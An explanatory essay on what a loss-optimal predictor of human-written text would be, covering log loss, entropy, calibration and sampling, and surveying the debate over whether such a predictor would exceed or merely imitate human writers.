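# What a loss-optimal predictor of human-written text would have to be

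## Next-token loss and what it means to be optimal at it

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out this way, in a stage called pretraining. Their developers collect trillions of words, most of them written by people, and adjust the program until its probabilities fit that text closely. Only later do they train it to hold a conversation. Pretraining is scored by how well the probabilities fit the text, and the best possible score can be derived in a few lines of mathematics. No existing system reaches that score for ordinary text, but people who study language models reason about it because training pushes models toward it. They disagree about what a system that reached it would be. Some expect it to understand authors and the world better than any author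 did, while others expect a faithful copy of human writing, including the mistakes.

### Tokens and log loss

The unit of prediction is the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. English has about three or four characters per token, according to *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026). Words can be split in odd places. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model receives as D, EEP, SEE and K.

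Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. After "The food was", it might put most of the probability on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". The loss at that step is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits and 1/1024 gives 10 bits. The loss is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and infinite if it gave it a probability of 0. The next-token loss is the average of these losses over the corpus (the whole body of training text), and lower is better.

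How low can it go? Write $p(w\mid s)$ for the true frequency with which token $w$ follows the preceding text $s$, and $q(w\mid s)$ for the model's probability. The expected loss after $s$ splits in two:

$$\sum_w p(w\mid s)\log\frac{1}{q(w\mid s)} \;=\; \sum_w p(w\mid s)\log\frac{1}{p(w\mid s)} \;+\; \sum_w p(w\mid s)\log\frac{p(w\mid s)}{q(w\mid s)}$$

The first term on the right is an entropy, the uncertainty left about the next token given everything the preceding text reveals. It does not contain $q$, so no improvement to the model can reduce it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true frequencies and the model's probabilities. It cannot be negative. (Since $\ln x \le x-1$, the divergence in natural logarithms is at least $1-\sum_w q(w\mid s)$, summed over tokens that can occur, which is at least zero.) It equals zero only when $q$ and $p$ agree on every token.

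Averaged over all contexts, next-token loss equals the entropy of the text plus the divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones. The loss-optimal predictor has zero divergence, so its probabilities equal the true frequencies of each continuation given the preceding text. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) state this as a proposition in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, with the condition that the minimum is unique only for contexts that occur in the corpus distribution. The loss does not constrain the model's predictions for contexts that have zero probability in that distribution.

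As *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out, we can't tell from the loss on a given word how much of it is entropy and how much is excess. Computing the entropy exactly would require knowing $p$, which nobody does, so researchers use bounds instead. For example, *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest loss among the models it compares, which is an upper bound on the entropy, apart from sampling error.

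### An example with a popular wrong answer

Suppose a question has one true answer and one popular false answer, each a single token. Of the writers who answer it in the corpus, 70% give the false answer and 30% give the true one, and nothing in the preceding text indicates which kind of writer is answering. Four predictors would score as follows.

| Probability on the false answer | Probability on the true answer | Average loss (bits) | Excess over the entropy (bits) |
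|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.05 | 2.17 |

The optimal predictor gives 0.7 to the false answer and 0.3 to the true one. The predictor that puts 0.95 on the truth does worst of the four, much worse than a coin flip, because seven times in ten it has given only 0.05 to what the writer wrote. Truth affects the score only through how often people write it. A false answer that the training distribution makes likely is called an imitative falsehood. The score also doesn't determine what the predictor "knows", since a system could represent the right answer well and still, correctly, give it a probability of 0.3.

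The 70/30 answer is optimal only if the predictor has no better evidence about what the writer will say. Suppose half of these pages come from a forum where 90% of writers get the answer wrong, and half from a forum where 50% do. The overall figure is still 70%. A predictor that ignores the forum has an average loss of 0.88 bits. One that recognizes the forum can give the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second, which lowers its average loss to 0.73 bits. A predictor can likewise lower its loss by using any clue to the writer's identity, education or mood that bears on the answer.

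### What the text is

Everything above depends on $p$, which covers many kinds of text besides conversation. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the sources of the 5.9 trillion tokens behind an openly documented model. Web pages make up 76.1%, academic PDFs (including their tables) 13.6% and computer code from GitHub 6.9%. The rest is mathematical web pages, papers in the typesetting language LaTeX and a small amount of encyclopedia text. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages into 24 formats. The full list, reproduced in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), includes news articles, legal notices, interview transcripts, structured data and spam, as well as discussion forums.

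Other collections cover a wider range of text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) gathers 30 openly licensed sources, including court rulings, patents going back to 1782, British parliamentary debates and transcripts of more than 470,000 hours of video. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a code corpus containing 4.6 million notebooks, documents that interleave explanation and code with the output printed when someone ran the code.

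The text-generating process is whatever caused a text to be as it is. For an offhand forum comment, that is mostly one person's thinking. For a speech or a textbook, it includes hours of revision and perhaps an editor, none of which shows on the page. In a paper's results section, the authors choose the words, but the measurements should depend on what was measured. Similarly, a news report depends on the event it describes, and the output in a computational notebook depends on the computer that ran the code. Predicting the next figure in a table is therefore partly a problem about whatever the table measures.

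Engineers also shape $p$ heavily. The Olmo 3 team started from 252.6 billion web documents, cut them to 38.8 billion with simple filters and then to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates, before choosing how much of each topic to use. They also repeated some material, so that 137 billion tokens of code became 409 billion in the final mix. "True frequencies" therefore means frequencies in a collection that somebody built. If a quality filter removed half the wrong answers in the example above, the optimum would move from 70% false to about 54%, with no change in what people believe.

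### Three different optima

People use "optimum" for at least three things, and an argument that is sound for one can fail for another. An appendix to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the model Chinchilla, separates them by splitting a trained model's loss into the loss of the exact conditional distribution, a penalty for the network's limited size, and a penalty for limited training.

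Here, "loss-optimal predictor" always means the exact conditional distribution $p$. Its frequencies are those of the wider distribution from which the corpus is sampled, not those of the training files. Almost any fifty-word passage in the corpus occurs there only once, so a program that memorised what came next would have a loss near zero on those files but do terribly on new text.

A network of a given size may be unable to represent $p$, however long it trains. It has a fixed number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and can use only a limited amount of preceding text. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) shows that the best predictor restricted to the last $l$ tokens has a loss equal to the entropy given those tokens, which is at least as high as the entropy given all the preceding text. In the forum example, if the site's name stood at the top of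 a long page and was no longer within the available context, the lowest achievable loss would be 0.88 bits instead of 0.73. The output stage can also limit the network. Many networks condense the context into $d$ numbers before turning them into probabilities for a much larger vocabulary. Saunshi and colleagues show that, in such networks, minimising the loss with the vocabulary's numerical representations held fixed guarantees agreement with $p$ only along $d$ directions.

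What training produces is a third thing again. Developers usually make about one pass over a finite corpus, taking small steps that lower the loss, and they stop when the budget runs out. The Chinchilla paper fitted this formula to its training runs, with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The 1.69 is an extrapolation to infinite size and infinite data for one corpus and one tokenization, so it warrants caution. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, Chinchilla's own size, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.08 nats for the network's size and 0.16 for limited training. Together these come to about a quarter of a nat, which means that the network typically gave the real next token about 78% of the probability it should have had. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the probability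 it gave the whole passage would be too low by a factor of roughly 50 billion.

A predictor with a low average loss can also make large errors in rare contexts. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that turning an average divergence into a guarantee for every context would require tracking each context's probability. If the 70/30 question came up once in every million tokens, the predictor that does worst on it in the table would add about two millionths of a bit to its average loss.

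Kalai and colleagues describe a case where the conclusion depends on which optimum is meant. If the training text contains no errors, the exact distribution produces none either. Trained models still would, because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, they predict that a model fresh out of pretraining will give false birthdays at least 20% of the time. These errors come from falling short of the optimum, unlike the 70% in the worked example, which comes from reaching it.

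### Predicting and sampling

A predictor assigns a probability to each possible next token. Generating text requires drawing a token from these probabilities, appending it and running the predictor again. The draw is usually controlled by the sampling temperature $T$, which replaces each probability $p$ with one proportional to $p^{1/T}$. At $T=1$ the probabilities stay the same, and the optimal predictor in the example gives the false answer 70% of the time. At $T=0.5$ it gives the false answer 84% of the time. As $T$ approaches zero, the false answer's share approaches 100%, even though the predictor still assigns the true answer a probability of 0.3. If the majority had been right, the same low temperature would have removed the minority's mistake.

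A predictor that exactly minimizes next-token loss, when sampled at temperature 1, produces text with the same distribution as the human text, mistakes included. This holds for texts of any length because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

When a model is only close to optimal, the uncertainty per token in its generated text need not match its loss. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains that the model always continues real text by a single token in training but continues its own output in generation, so small errors lead to later ones. The uncertainty tends to start level with the loss and then climb as the text gets longer. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives a worst-case bound under which even a loss very near its minimum guarantees little about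 long generated passages. Bad samples are therefore weak evidence about how good the underlying predictions are.

The probabilities also don't determine how a program computes them, since two programs with identical outputs have identical loss. Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this with evolution, which shaped human brains for reproduction without making people think about reproduction while they do arithmetic.

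### Base models and further training

All of this concerns base models, which have been trained only to predict text. The assistants that the public uses have been trained further to follow instructions and to earn rewards for good answers. The log-loss argument does not apply to them, because corpus frequencies are no longer the target.

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The exact optimum must be calibrated, but calibration is a much weaker property, since a forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day also has it. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and clearly worse calibration afterwards. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested calibration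 on the meaning of whole answers, using four datasets. They sampled each model repeatedly at temperature 1, grouped answers that meant the same thing, and compared the largest group's share of the samples with how often its answer was right. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they wrote out their reasoning first. Models with further training were not reliably calibrated.

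Their explanation is based on the loss. If a model is 70% confident in its top answers to some set of questions but only 60% of them are right, shifting probability away from those answers would lower its loss, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. This argument concerns local improvements, so it doesn't require the model to be near the global optimum.

The stages are not cleanly separated. Olmo 3's base model had a late training phase of 100 billion tokens that included question-and-answer and instruction-following data. The model was still learning to predict text, but some of that text already resembled an assistant's work.

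### The question

In one sense, the question is already settled mathematically, since a loss-optimal predictor is $p$. The dispute is over what computing $p$ for human-written text would take, what sort of thing could do it, and whether we can learn much from the answer about the networks people actually train. There are four main positions.

- Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what people write is harder than being a person who writes it, so that the task does not top out at human intelligence.
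- On a second view the optimum is a faithful imitator, which reproduces human errors at the rate humans make them, and a lower loss only makes the copy more exact.
- The pseudonymous writer janus, in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, describes a simulator: a model that can continue text as any process found in its training data would, once the context has indicated which process that is.
- Sceptics of the whole exercise reply that the minimum of a loss function says little about a trained network, whose behaviour depends on its architecture, its limits and the path its training took.

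## The view that predicting people takes more than being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, posted on 8 April 2023, Yudkowsky argues that training on human writing doesn't limit a model to the intelligence of the people who wrote it. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's models, but he uses it for language models in general.) A common first reaction to next-token prediction is to assume such a limit. One reader of the essay had heard this from skilled Google engineers, who reasoned that the internet is itself at human level. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. He argues that the difficulty of this job doesn't top out at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it, and gives a series of cases in which a text is easier to write than to predict.

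### When the answer comes first

Yudkowsky supposes that the internet contains a list of triples, each giving the product of two prime numbers followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list picked the primes and multiplied them. A predictor reads from left to right, so it sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. For 8,633 it could find 89 and 97 by trying small divisors. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but factoring the product is so hard that widely used encryption depends on the difficulty.

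The product determines both primes, so the only uncertainty about what follows it is which prime comes first, and that is at most one bit. The loss-optimal predictor gets everything else right every time. If the primes had 300 digits, a predictor that had learned everything about the list except how to factor would lose about a thousand bits on each triple.

If the list gave the two primes first and the product last, it would contain the same information, but a predictor would only need to multiply. Tom Shlomi, replying to Yudkowsky, explained why the order matters. A predictor that follows a process in the order it happened need not do better than the process itself, but texts often give an outcome before the details that led to it. For example, a record of a chess game may name the winner above the moves.

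Yudkowsky's other example of this kind uses hashes. A hash function turns any text into a scrambled string of fixed length. It is easy to compute, but cryptographers design it to be impractical to reverse. A person can make a list of hashes and their plaintexts (the original texts) by choosing some plaintexts and running the function on them. A model would have to reverse the function to predict a plaintext from the hash printed before it. The reader who had argued with the Google engineers reported that this example changed the engineers' minds.

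Yudkowsky contrasts prediction with the training of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces examples and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A network that had to produce convincing pairs of hashes and plaintexts could pick the plaintext, compute its hash and print the hash first. A predictor can't do this because somebody else has already chosen the hash. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted the analogy in a comment to Yudkowsky, because a GAN that had to complete a given text convincingly would face an even harder task than a next-token predictor. The more useful contrast is between making up a whole example and finishing one that somebody else began.

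Yudkowsky concludes from these cases that a predictor can need more intelligence than the generator has. Factoring alone is enough to show this. He also makes the stronger claim that predicting a particular thing generally takes more intelligence than generating a realistic one. The examples don't establish that. A model that has just read a difficult proof can predict a second copy of it without being able to prove anything, so determining whether the claim holds as a rule requires a formal comparison of the two tasks.

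### When the text records an event

Scientists writing a results section only have to report what they measured, but a model that has read only the introduction and methods has to predict what the experiment would show. A reader of *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an earlier post on the same question, observed that if people could do this, they wouldn't have needed to run the experiment. News stories and records of stock prices present a similar problem.

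A newsletter from mid-2026, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, borrows a medical version of the argument from Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors who know nothing about a new disease write up their patients' case histories, including that of a bat farmer who comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. A crude predictor might guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To keep improving across many such histories, a predictor would need something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors never had.

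These cases differ from factoring because the earlier text usually doesn't determine what comes next. If a certain kind of trial succeeds 60% of the time and nothing in the write-up indicates which trials will, even the loss-optimal predictor can only assign each one a 60% chance of success. People may fail to foretell a result because they lack the ability or because the information isn't there, and a better predictor would help only in the first case. It may do much better than people on a chemistry paper, where known physics constrains the result, but it can't do better on the winning numbers in a report of a fair lottery. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how much of the internet is like the chemistry paper.

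### When the writer had more time

A lot of published text took hours or days to write. Yudkowsky points out that GPT-4 has to predict each word of it in a fixed number of steps, perhaps 200. A network passes its input through a stack of layers, one after another, and the number of layers limits how long a chain of computation it can complete before it has to give its probabilities. A person can spend an hour on a rap battle, while the network has to predict each line as it comes. (Commenters noted that people can also rap on the fly.)

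Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, described the same limit to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023. Asked why models seemed poor at multi-step reasoning, he said they were quite good at it when allowed to think out loud but bad at it otherwise.

This case is about networks of a given size. The exact conditional distribution has no layers or time limit, so a network's time limit doesn't make the optimum itself more capable. But a network close to the optimum would have to do in one pass what took the writer many attempts. Revision may also make some text easier to predict, since a careful editor removes slips and inconsistencies that no reader could anticipate.

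### The invented word and the actress

In Yudkowsky's next example, somebody asks a person to make up random words, and the person says, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, has perhaps also read everything the speaker ever posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. He says that GPTs are not at this level. The speaker's task is easy because any made-up word will do, but the predictor has to predict the particular word this speaker is about to say.

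A probability of 20% is a loss of 2.3 bits. If the speaker had drawn five letters at random, any predictor's loss on the word would have been 23.5 bits, so this mind would have extracted about 21 bits of information about the choice from the speaker's earlier words. It is unknown whether those words contain that much information. If the choice depended on a passing brain state that left no trace in earlier text, the true frequencies would be spread over millions of words, and even the loss-optimal predictor would give this one far less than 20%. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit also objects, in reply to Yudkowsky, that a mind with limited resources would hardly devote them to this.

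Yudkowsky thinks the example shows that it would be wrong to picture such a mind as a machine that can behave like any person, plus a smaller part that works out which person to be. Identifying the speaker precisely enough to expect "mongo", he argues, is much harder than saying "mongo". He compares it to a person predicting how a flint handaxe will chip, who doesn't have a difficult ability to be any handaxe and an easy ability to pick the right one. Christiano agreed that "figure out who to simulate, then simulate them" is probably a bad description of what GPT does, but thought that a lot of its ability might come from copying human thought processes.

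The same reasoning applies to mistakes. Suppose a child adds the tops and the bottoms of two fractions and writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A teacher who expected the child to write 2/5 has made no error, and usually knows that the right answer is 5/6. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their mistakes and plays that person on stage. If she predicts correctly, her performance contains as many errors as the real person's speech, but she isn't as error-prone as that person.

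Yudkowsky agrees with people who call the optimum a faithful imitator, at least about its output at temperature 1, but disagrees with them about what produces that output. The actress example shows only that a flawed performance is compatible with greater ability. A simple program that adds the tops and bottoms of fractions would also predict the child's answer, even if it couldn't work out the right one. Kulveit argues that rerunning the process behind a systematic error is often the simplest way to predict it. The case for greater ability is stronger with a whole corpus, because a predictor then has to tell from a few lines which of many possible mistakes a writer is likely to make, and when the same writer will get things right.

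### Sutskever's version

Yudkowsky credits Sutskever with a short version of the argument: text is the shadow of whatever caused it, so learning to predict the text means learning to predict those causes. Sutskever explained what he meant in two interviews in March 2023.

In the first, Patel suggested that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever disagreed, saying that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He argued that the statistics of text result from the thoughts, feelings and ideas of the people who write it, so a network that compresses those statistics well enough has to capture their causes. If the network understands how people's characteristics lead to their behavior, he added, one could ask it what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. It should be able to extrapolate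 to such a person "to a pretty decent degree", even if nobody like that exists.

The other interview was with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, the day after GPT-4 came out. According to the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and said that more accurate prediction gives a network a higher-resolution picture of the world behind the text. His example was a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. A reader has to have followed the clues to predict that name well. He also said that networks trained only on text have learned that red is more like orange than like blue. He said that visual facts enter text slowly, but that there are trillions of words of text that can contain them.

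Sutskever could also cite an early experiment. Before GPT-1, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found that one of its units tracked whether the review was positive or negative, though the network hadn't been trained to identify sentiment. Prediction did lead the network to a cause of the text in this case, although a reviewer's opinion is much easier to infer than a murderer's identity.

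His claim about underlying processes follows fairly naturally from the loss wherever knowing the process makes the next token easier to predict, but his claim about the wise person doesn't. Ordinary authors write most internet texts that introduce a person of superhuman wisdom, so the loss-optimal predictor would continue such a text as an ordinary author would. If the description never occurs in the corpus distribution, the loss doesn't constrain the continuation. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggested that a model given the heading of an extensively verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still unproved, might go on to write a valid proof. This suggestion has the same problem. Whether a network would extrapolate this way depends on how it generalizes beyond its training text, which the minimum value of the loss doesn't determine.

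Sutskever has since become less confident about that generalization. In November 2025 he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He still described pretraining data as people's projection of the world onto text, but he doubted that training at a hundred times the scale would transform everything.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, cites AlphaGo, which learned from many human games of Go and then beat the best human players. AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself, with winning as the reward, and it searched ahead during games. It is good evidence that learning from human data need not limit a system to human ability, but it doesn't show what prediction alone can do.

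### A narrower argument

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* reaches a more limited conclusion with fewer assumptions. It begins with the opposing argument that a model can predict text written entirely by humans by modelling humans, so it needs no information that humans lack. For instance, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it isn't on the internet, and learning it wouldn't help the model predict text there.

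The process that generates human-written text includes more than the writers, because they also copy down what other things produce. Suppose the internet contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. Even if a human typed the moves, a model could lower its loss on them by learning to play at Stockfish's level. In the post, a network has "learned chess" if it contains a working chess engine, or if somebody could easily build one by repeatedly giving the model the beginning of a Stockfish game and playing the move it predicts. The post doesn't claim that any real network could do this, only that human authorship of the text doesn't rule it out.

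The example depends on what the corpus contains. A commenter called titotal imagined removing every game played by a computer. A very advanced model would then learn the psychology of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history, which would require a brilliant understanding of chess. But it would be learning to play human chess, and the chess engine Stockfish would easily beat it. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, since his actress would also lose on purpose when her character loses. It does show that the ability a task requires can differ from the ability its output displays, so a model could be very good at predicting Carlsen without ever playing better than him.

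### What the examples establish

The weak conclusion from these arguments is that the training objective doesn't stop rewarding ability at the human level. A model that matched the best human at predicting text would still have excess loss on the factors, the case histories and the identities of authors, and more ability would lower that loss. One of Yudkowsky's defenders put this in terms of the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network lowers the loss. At human-level ability, the gradient still points toward more ability, whether or not training ever gets near the minimum. Kulveit and Christiano both accept the weak conclusion, though Kulveit doesn't think all of Yudkowsky's reasoning supports it.

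This view does not specify how strongly next-token loss rewards predictive ability beyond a person's. The loss counts every token equally, so in "Nairobi, the capital of Kenya", predicting "capital" matters as much as predicting "Kenya". Lists of hashes are also so rare that they barely affect the average loss.

Yudkowsky goes further in his essay, calling it "naked mathematical truth" that the task of GPTs is harder than being an actual human. He adds that because the task is both different and harder, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

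Kulveit replies to Yudkowsky that the comparison of difficulty is a "type error". Human brains also predict signals from their senses, and doing that perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. We can compare tasks only after specifying how well each must be done. Predicting the activity of one's own retina well enough to live a normal life is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but that isn't very informative. If the standard for text is GPT-4's own performance, neither task is clearly harder, because humans and GPT-4 would each fail at the other's task. Christiano made a similar complaint, using an encrypted game of rock-paper-scissors as an example, and guessed that reaching GPT-4's loss is probably much easier than doing what humans do as well as they do it.

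Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the simpler point that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. In the essay, he had answered "Nope" to people who say that training on human text can't produce abilities humans lack. He agreed that the prediction task is not harder than the tasks humans evolved for if both must be done perfectly, and didn't think he had claimed it was.

In December 2024, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong accused Yudkowsky of a motte-and-bailey, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claims were that GPTs are predictors, not imitators or simulators, and that their task is harder than being a human. The modest ones were that GPTs are trained on a prediction task and that being a human isn't enough to solve it. The reviewer thought *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* made the modest case better. A defender replied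 that "harder than being a human" means harder than performing as well as a human does, which is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this.

That reading makes the sentence about difficulty defensible, but it removes most of the support for the sentence about thinking. If nearly every task is harder than being human in this sense, we can't infer from the difficulty of text prediction what sort of mind it will produce. As the reviewer pointed out, the sort of mind depends on whether the task is different. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, doubts that the difference is so large, since at the level where an AI predicts tokens, a person predicts sense data.

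Christiano shares Yudkowsky's expectation that GPTs will think in ways very unlike humans, but he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say. The loss alone doesn't answer this. In his comment to Yudkowsky, he proposed asking a model for the outcome of a news story both directly and by having it predict a person reasoning step by step about what will happen. If the predicted person does better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do in people. Christiano thinks a model near the optimum would gain almost nothing from such copying except a little extra computation. But he expected AI to transform the world well before models get that close, and until they do, the question has to be answered by experiment.

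## The view that the optimum copies people, errors included

Yudkowsky accepts that a loss-optimal predictor's samples would contain as many mistakes as human writing, just as his actress makes the mistakes of the person she plays. Others agree, but see no need to posit an actress separate from the person she plays. They think training on human writing produces an imitation of human writers that becomes more exact as loss falls. At the optimum, the imitation would have the writers' knowledge and make their mistakes. Two arguments support this view, one about whether anyone could tell the copy from the original and one about how well the copy would score on a test.

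### Telling the copy from the original

Suppose a judge reads the start of a document that a person wrote, followed by a continuation that came either from that person or from the model, sampled at temperature 1. The judge may use any test that gives a yes or a no from the text alone, such as whether it contains a spelling mistake or the popular wrong answer to a question. If the model's probability for every next token equals the human frequency, then so does its probability for every whole continuation, and each test gives a yes equally often for the person and the model. Since a test can be a check for errors, human errors must appear in the samples at human rates. A model that misspelled "accommodate" less often than people do would fail the spelling test just as surely as one that misspelled it more often, and its loss would be higher than necessary. (TruthfulQA, a set of questions that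 many people answer wrongly, measures whether real models repeat such errors.)

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, work out how much of this holds for a model that falls short of the optimum. They define a test's advantage as the difference between how often it gives a yes on the model's text and how often it gives one on the human text. If the model's loss exceeds the entropy by $\delta$ nats per token, then for any test that reads the next $k$ tokens,

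$$\text{advantage} \le \sqrt{\frac{k\,\delta}{2}}$$

At the optimum, $\delta$ is zero, so no test has any advantage. The bound loosens quickly as $\delta$ grows. With Chinchilla's estimated excess of about a quarter of a nat per token, it reaches 1 at eight tokens. No advantage can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for longer passages. To limit the advantage of every possible test on a 1,000-token passage to one percentage point, the excess could be at most 0.0000002 nats per token.

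They prove more in their main theorem by considering only tests that a network of limited size could carry out. If such a test had an advantage of $a$, making the continuations it flags slightly less likely would lower the model's loss by at least $a^2/4k$ per token. So if a model has the lowest loss possible at its size, and a slightly larger one can't improve on it by that much, no such test exists. The proof covers recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time and carry a working memory forward. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at each size, which real training doesn't guarantee.

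These tests use only the text, and some errors can't be detected that way. Suppose news stories describe a council debate and then report the vote. 60% of motions pass, nothing earlier in a story hints at the result, and reporters always get it right. The loss-optimal predictor gives "passed" a probability of 0.6. If it completes a reporter's half-written story by sampling from its probabilities, its result will match the real vote only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A reader would have to check with the council to find the errors. The claim that the predictor makes "human errors at human rates" is therefore true of errors that a reader could find in the text itself, but it understates the predictor's error rate when the writer had seen something that the preceding text doesn't reveal.

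### Why samples earn an average score

Suppose three authors have answered quiz questions in the corpus. Anna gets 90% right, Ben 60% and Carla 30%. Anna wrote 20% of the answers, Ben 50% and Carla 30%, and nothing in the text indicates who is answering. The samples of the loss-optimal predictor will be right 57% of the time:

$$0.2\times 90\% + 0.5\times 60\% + 0.3\times 30\% = 57\%$$

The general argument is just as short. Let $w_i$ be author $i$'s share of the answers, $f_i(y\mid x)$ the probability that this author gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $r(x,y)$ the mark for that answer. The optimal predictor's probabilities are the mixture $\sum_i w_i f_i(y\mid x)$, so its expected mark on the question is

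$$\sum_y \Big(\sum_i w_i f_i(y\mid x)\Big)\, r(x,y) \;=\; \sum_i w_i \Big(\sum_y f_i(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The bracket on the right is author $i$'s own expected mark. Averaged over the whole quiz, the predictor's score is the weighted average of the authors' scores. The weights add up to 1, so the predictor's score can't exceed the best author's. This also holds when the answers are whole essays or proofs, because the predictor's distribution over long answers is also a mixture of the authors' distributions.

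In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this for authors who each contribute an equal share of the text. The proof applies to sampling at temperature 1. They also show that sampling at a low temperature can sometimes produce better output than the best author's.

The predictor can also get past the limit without a change of temperature. The derivation for a whole quiz assumes that each author wrote the same share of the answers to every question, but people tend to write about what they know. Suppose half the quiz is medicine and half is law. Anna, now a doctor, gets 90% of the medical questions right and 50% of the legal ones. Ben, a lawyer, has the reverse scores, and Carla gets 30% on both. None of them scores above 70% on the whole quiz. But if Anna wrote 80% of the medical answers in the corpus and Ben 80% of the legal ones, with 10% from each of the other two, the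 predictor's samples score 80% on both halves. Zhang and colleagues mention this possibility, which they call Bayesian weighting, and leave it for future work.

The remaining limit is that, on any one question, samples at temperature 1 can't do better than the author who does best on it. In a corpus with millions of authors, that limit could be well above what any one person can do across all subjects. But the samples still can't be reliably correct on a question that every author gets wrong.

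### Sutton's case for a ceiling

The best-known defender of a human ceiling is Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award and helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say" but can't predict what will happen. He argued that people have a model of the world, and that mimicking people doesn't amount to building one.

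Sutton's reason is that language models have no ground truth. Someone who predicts an event can see what happens and correct the prediction. A language model in a conversation has no goal, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong, and it doesn't change when the other person's response is unexpected. Patel objected that next-token prediction is predicting what comes next and updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response.

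Patel is right that in pretraining the next token comes from outside the model, and the size of the correction depends on how badly the model predicted it. When the text is a table of measurements, predicting what a person wrote is nearly the same as predicting what happened. Sutton is right that a model whose parameters are fixed after training doesn't learn from unexpected events in any lasting way. He also has a point about actions. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients. In their case notes, patients on the drug die more often, so a loss-optimal predictor of those notes will give those patients a higher chance of death, even if the drug saves lives. To learn the drug's effect, the predictor would need other text, such as reports of randomized trials, or enough medical knowledge to infer why the doctors chose those patients.

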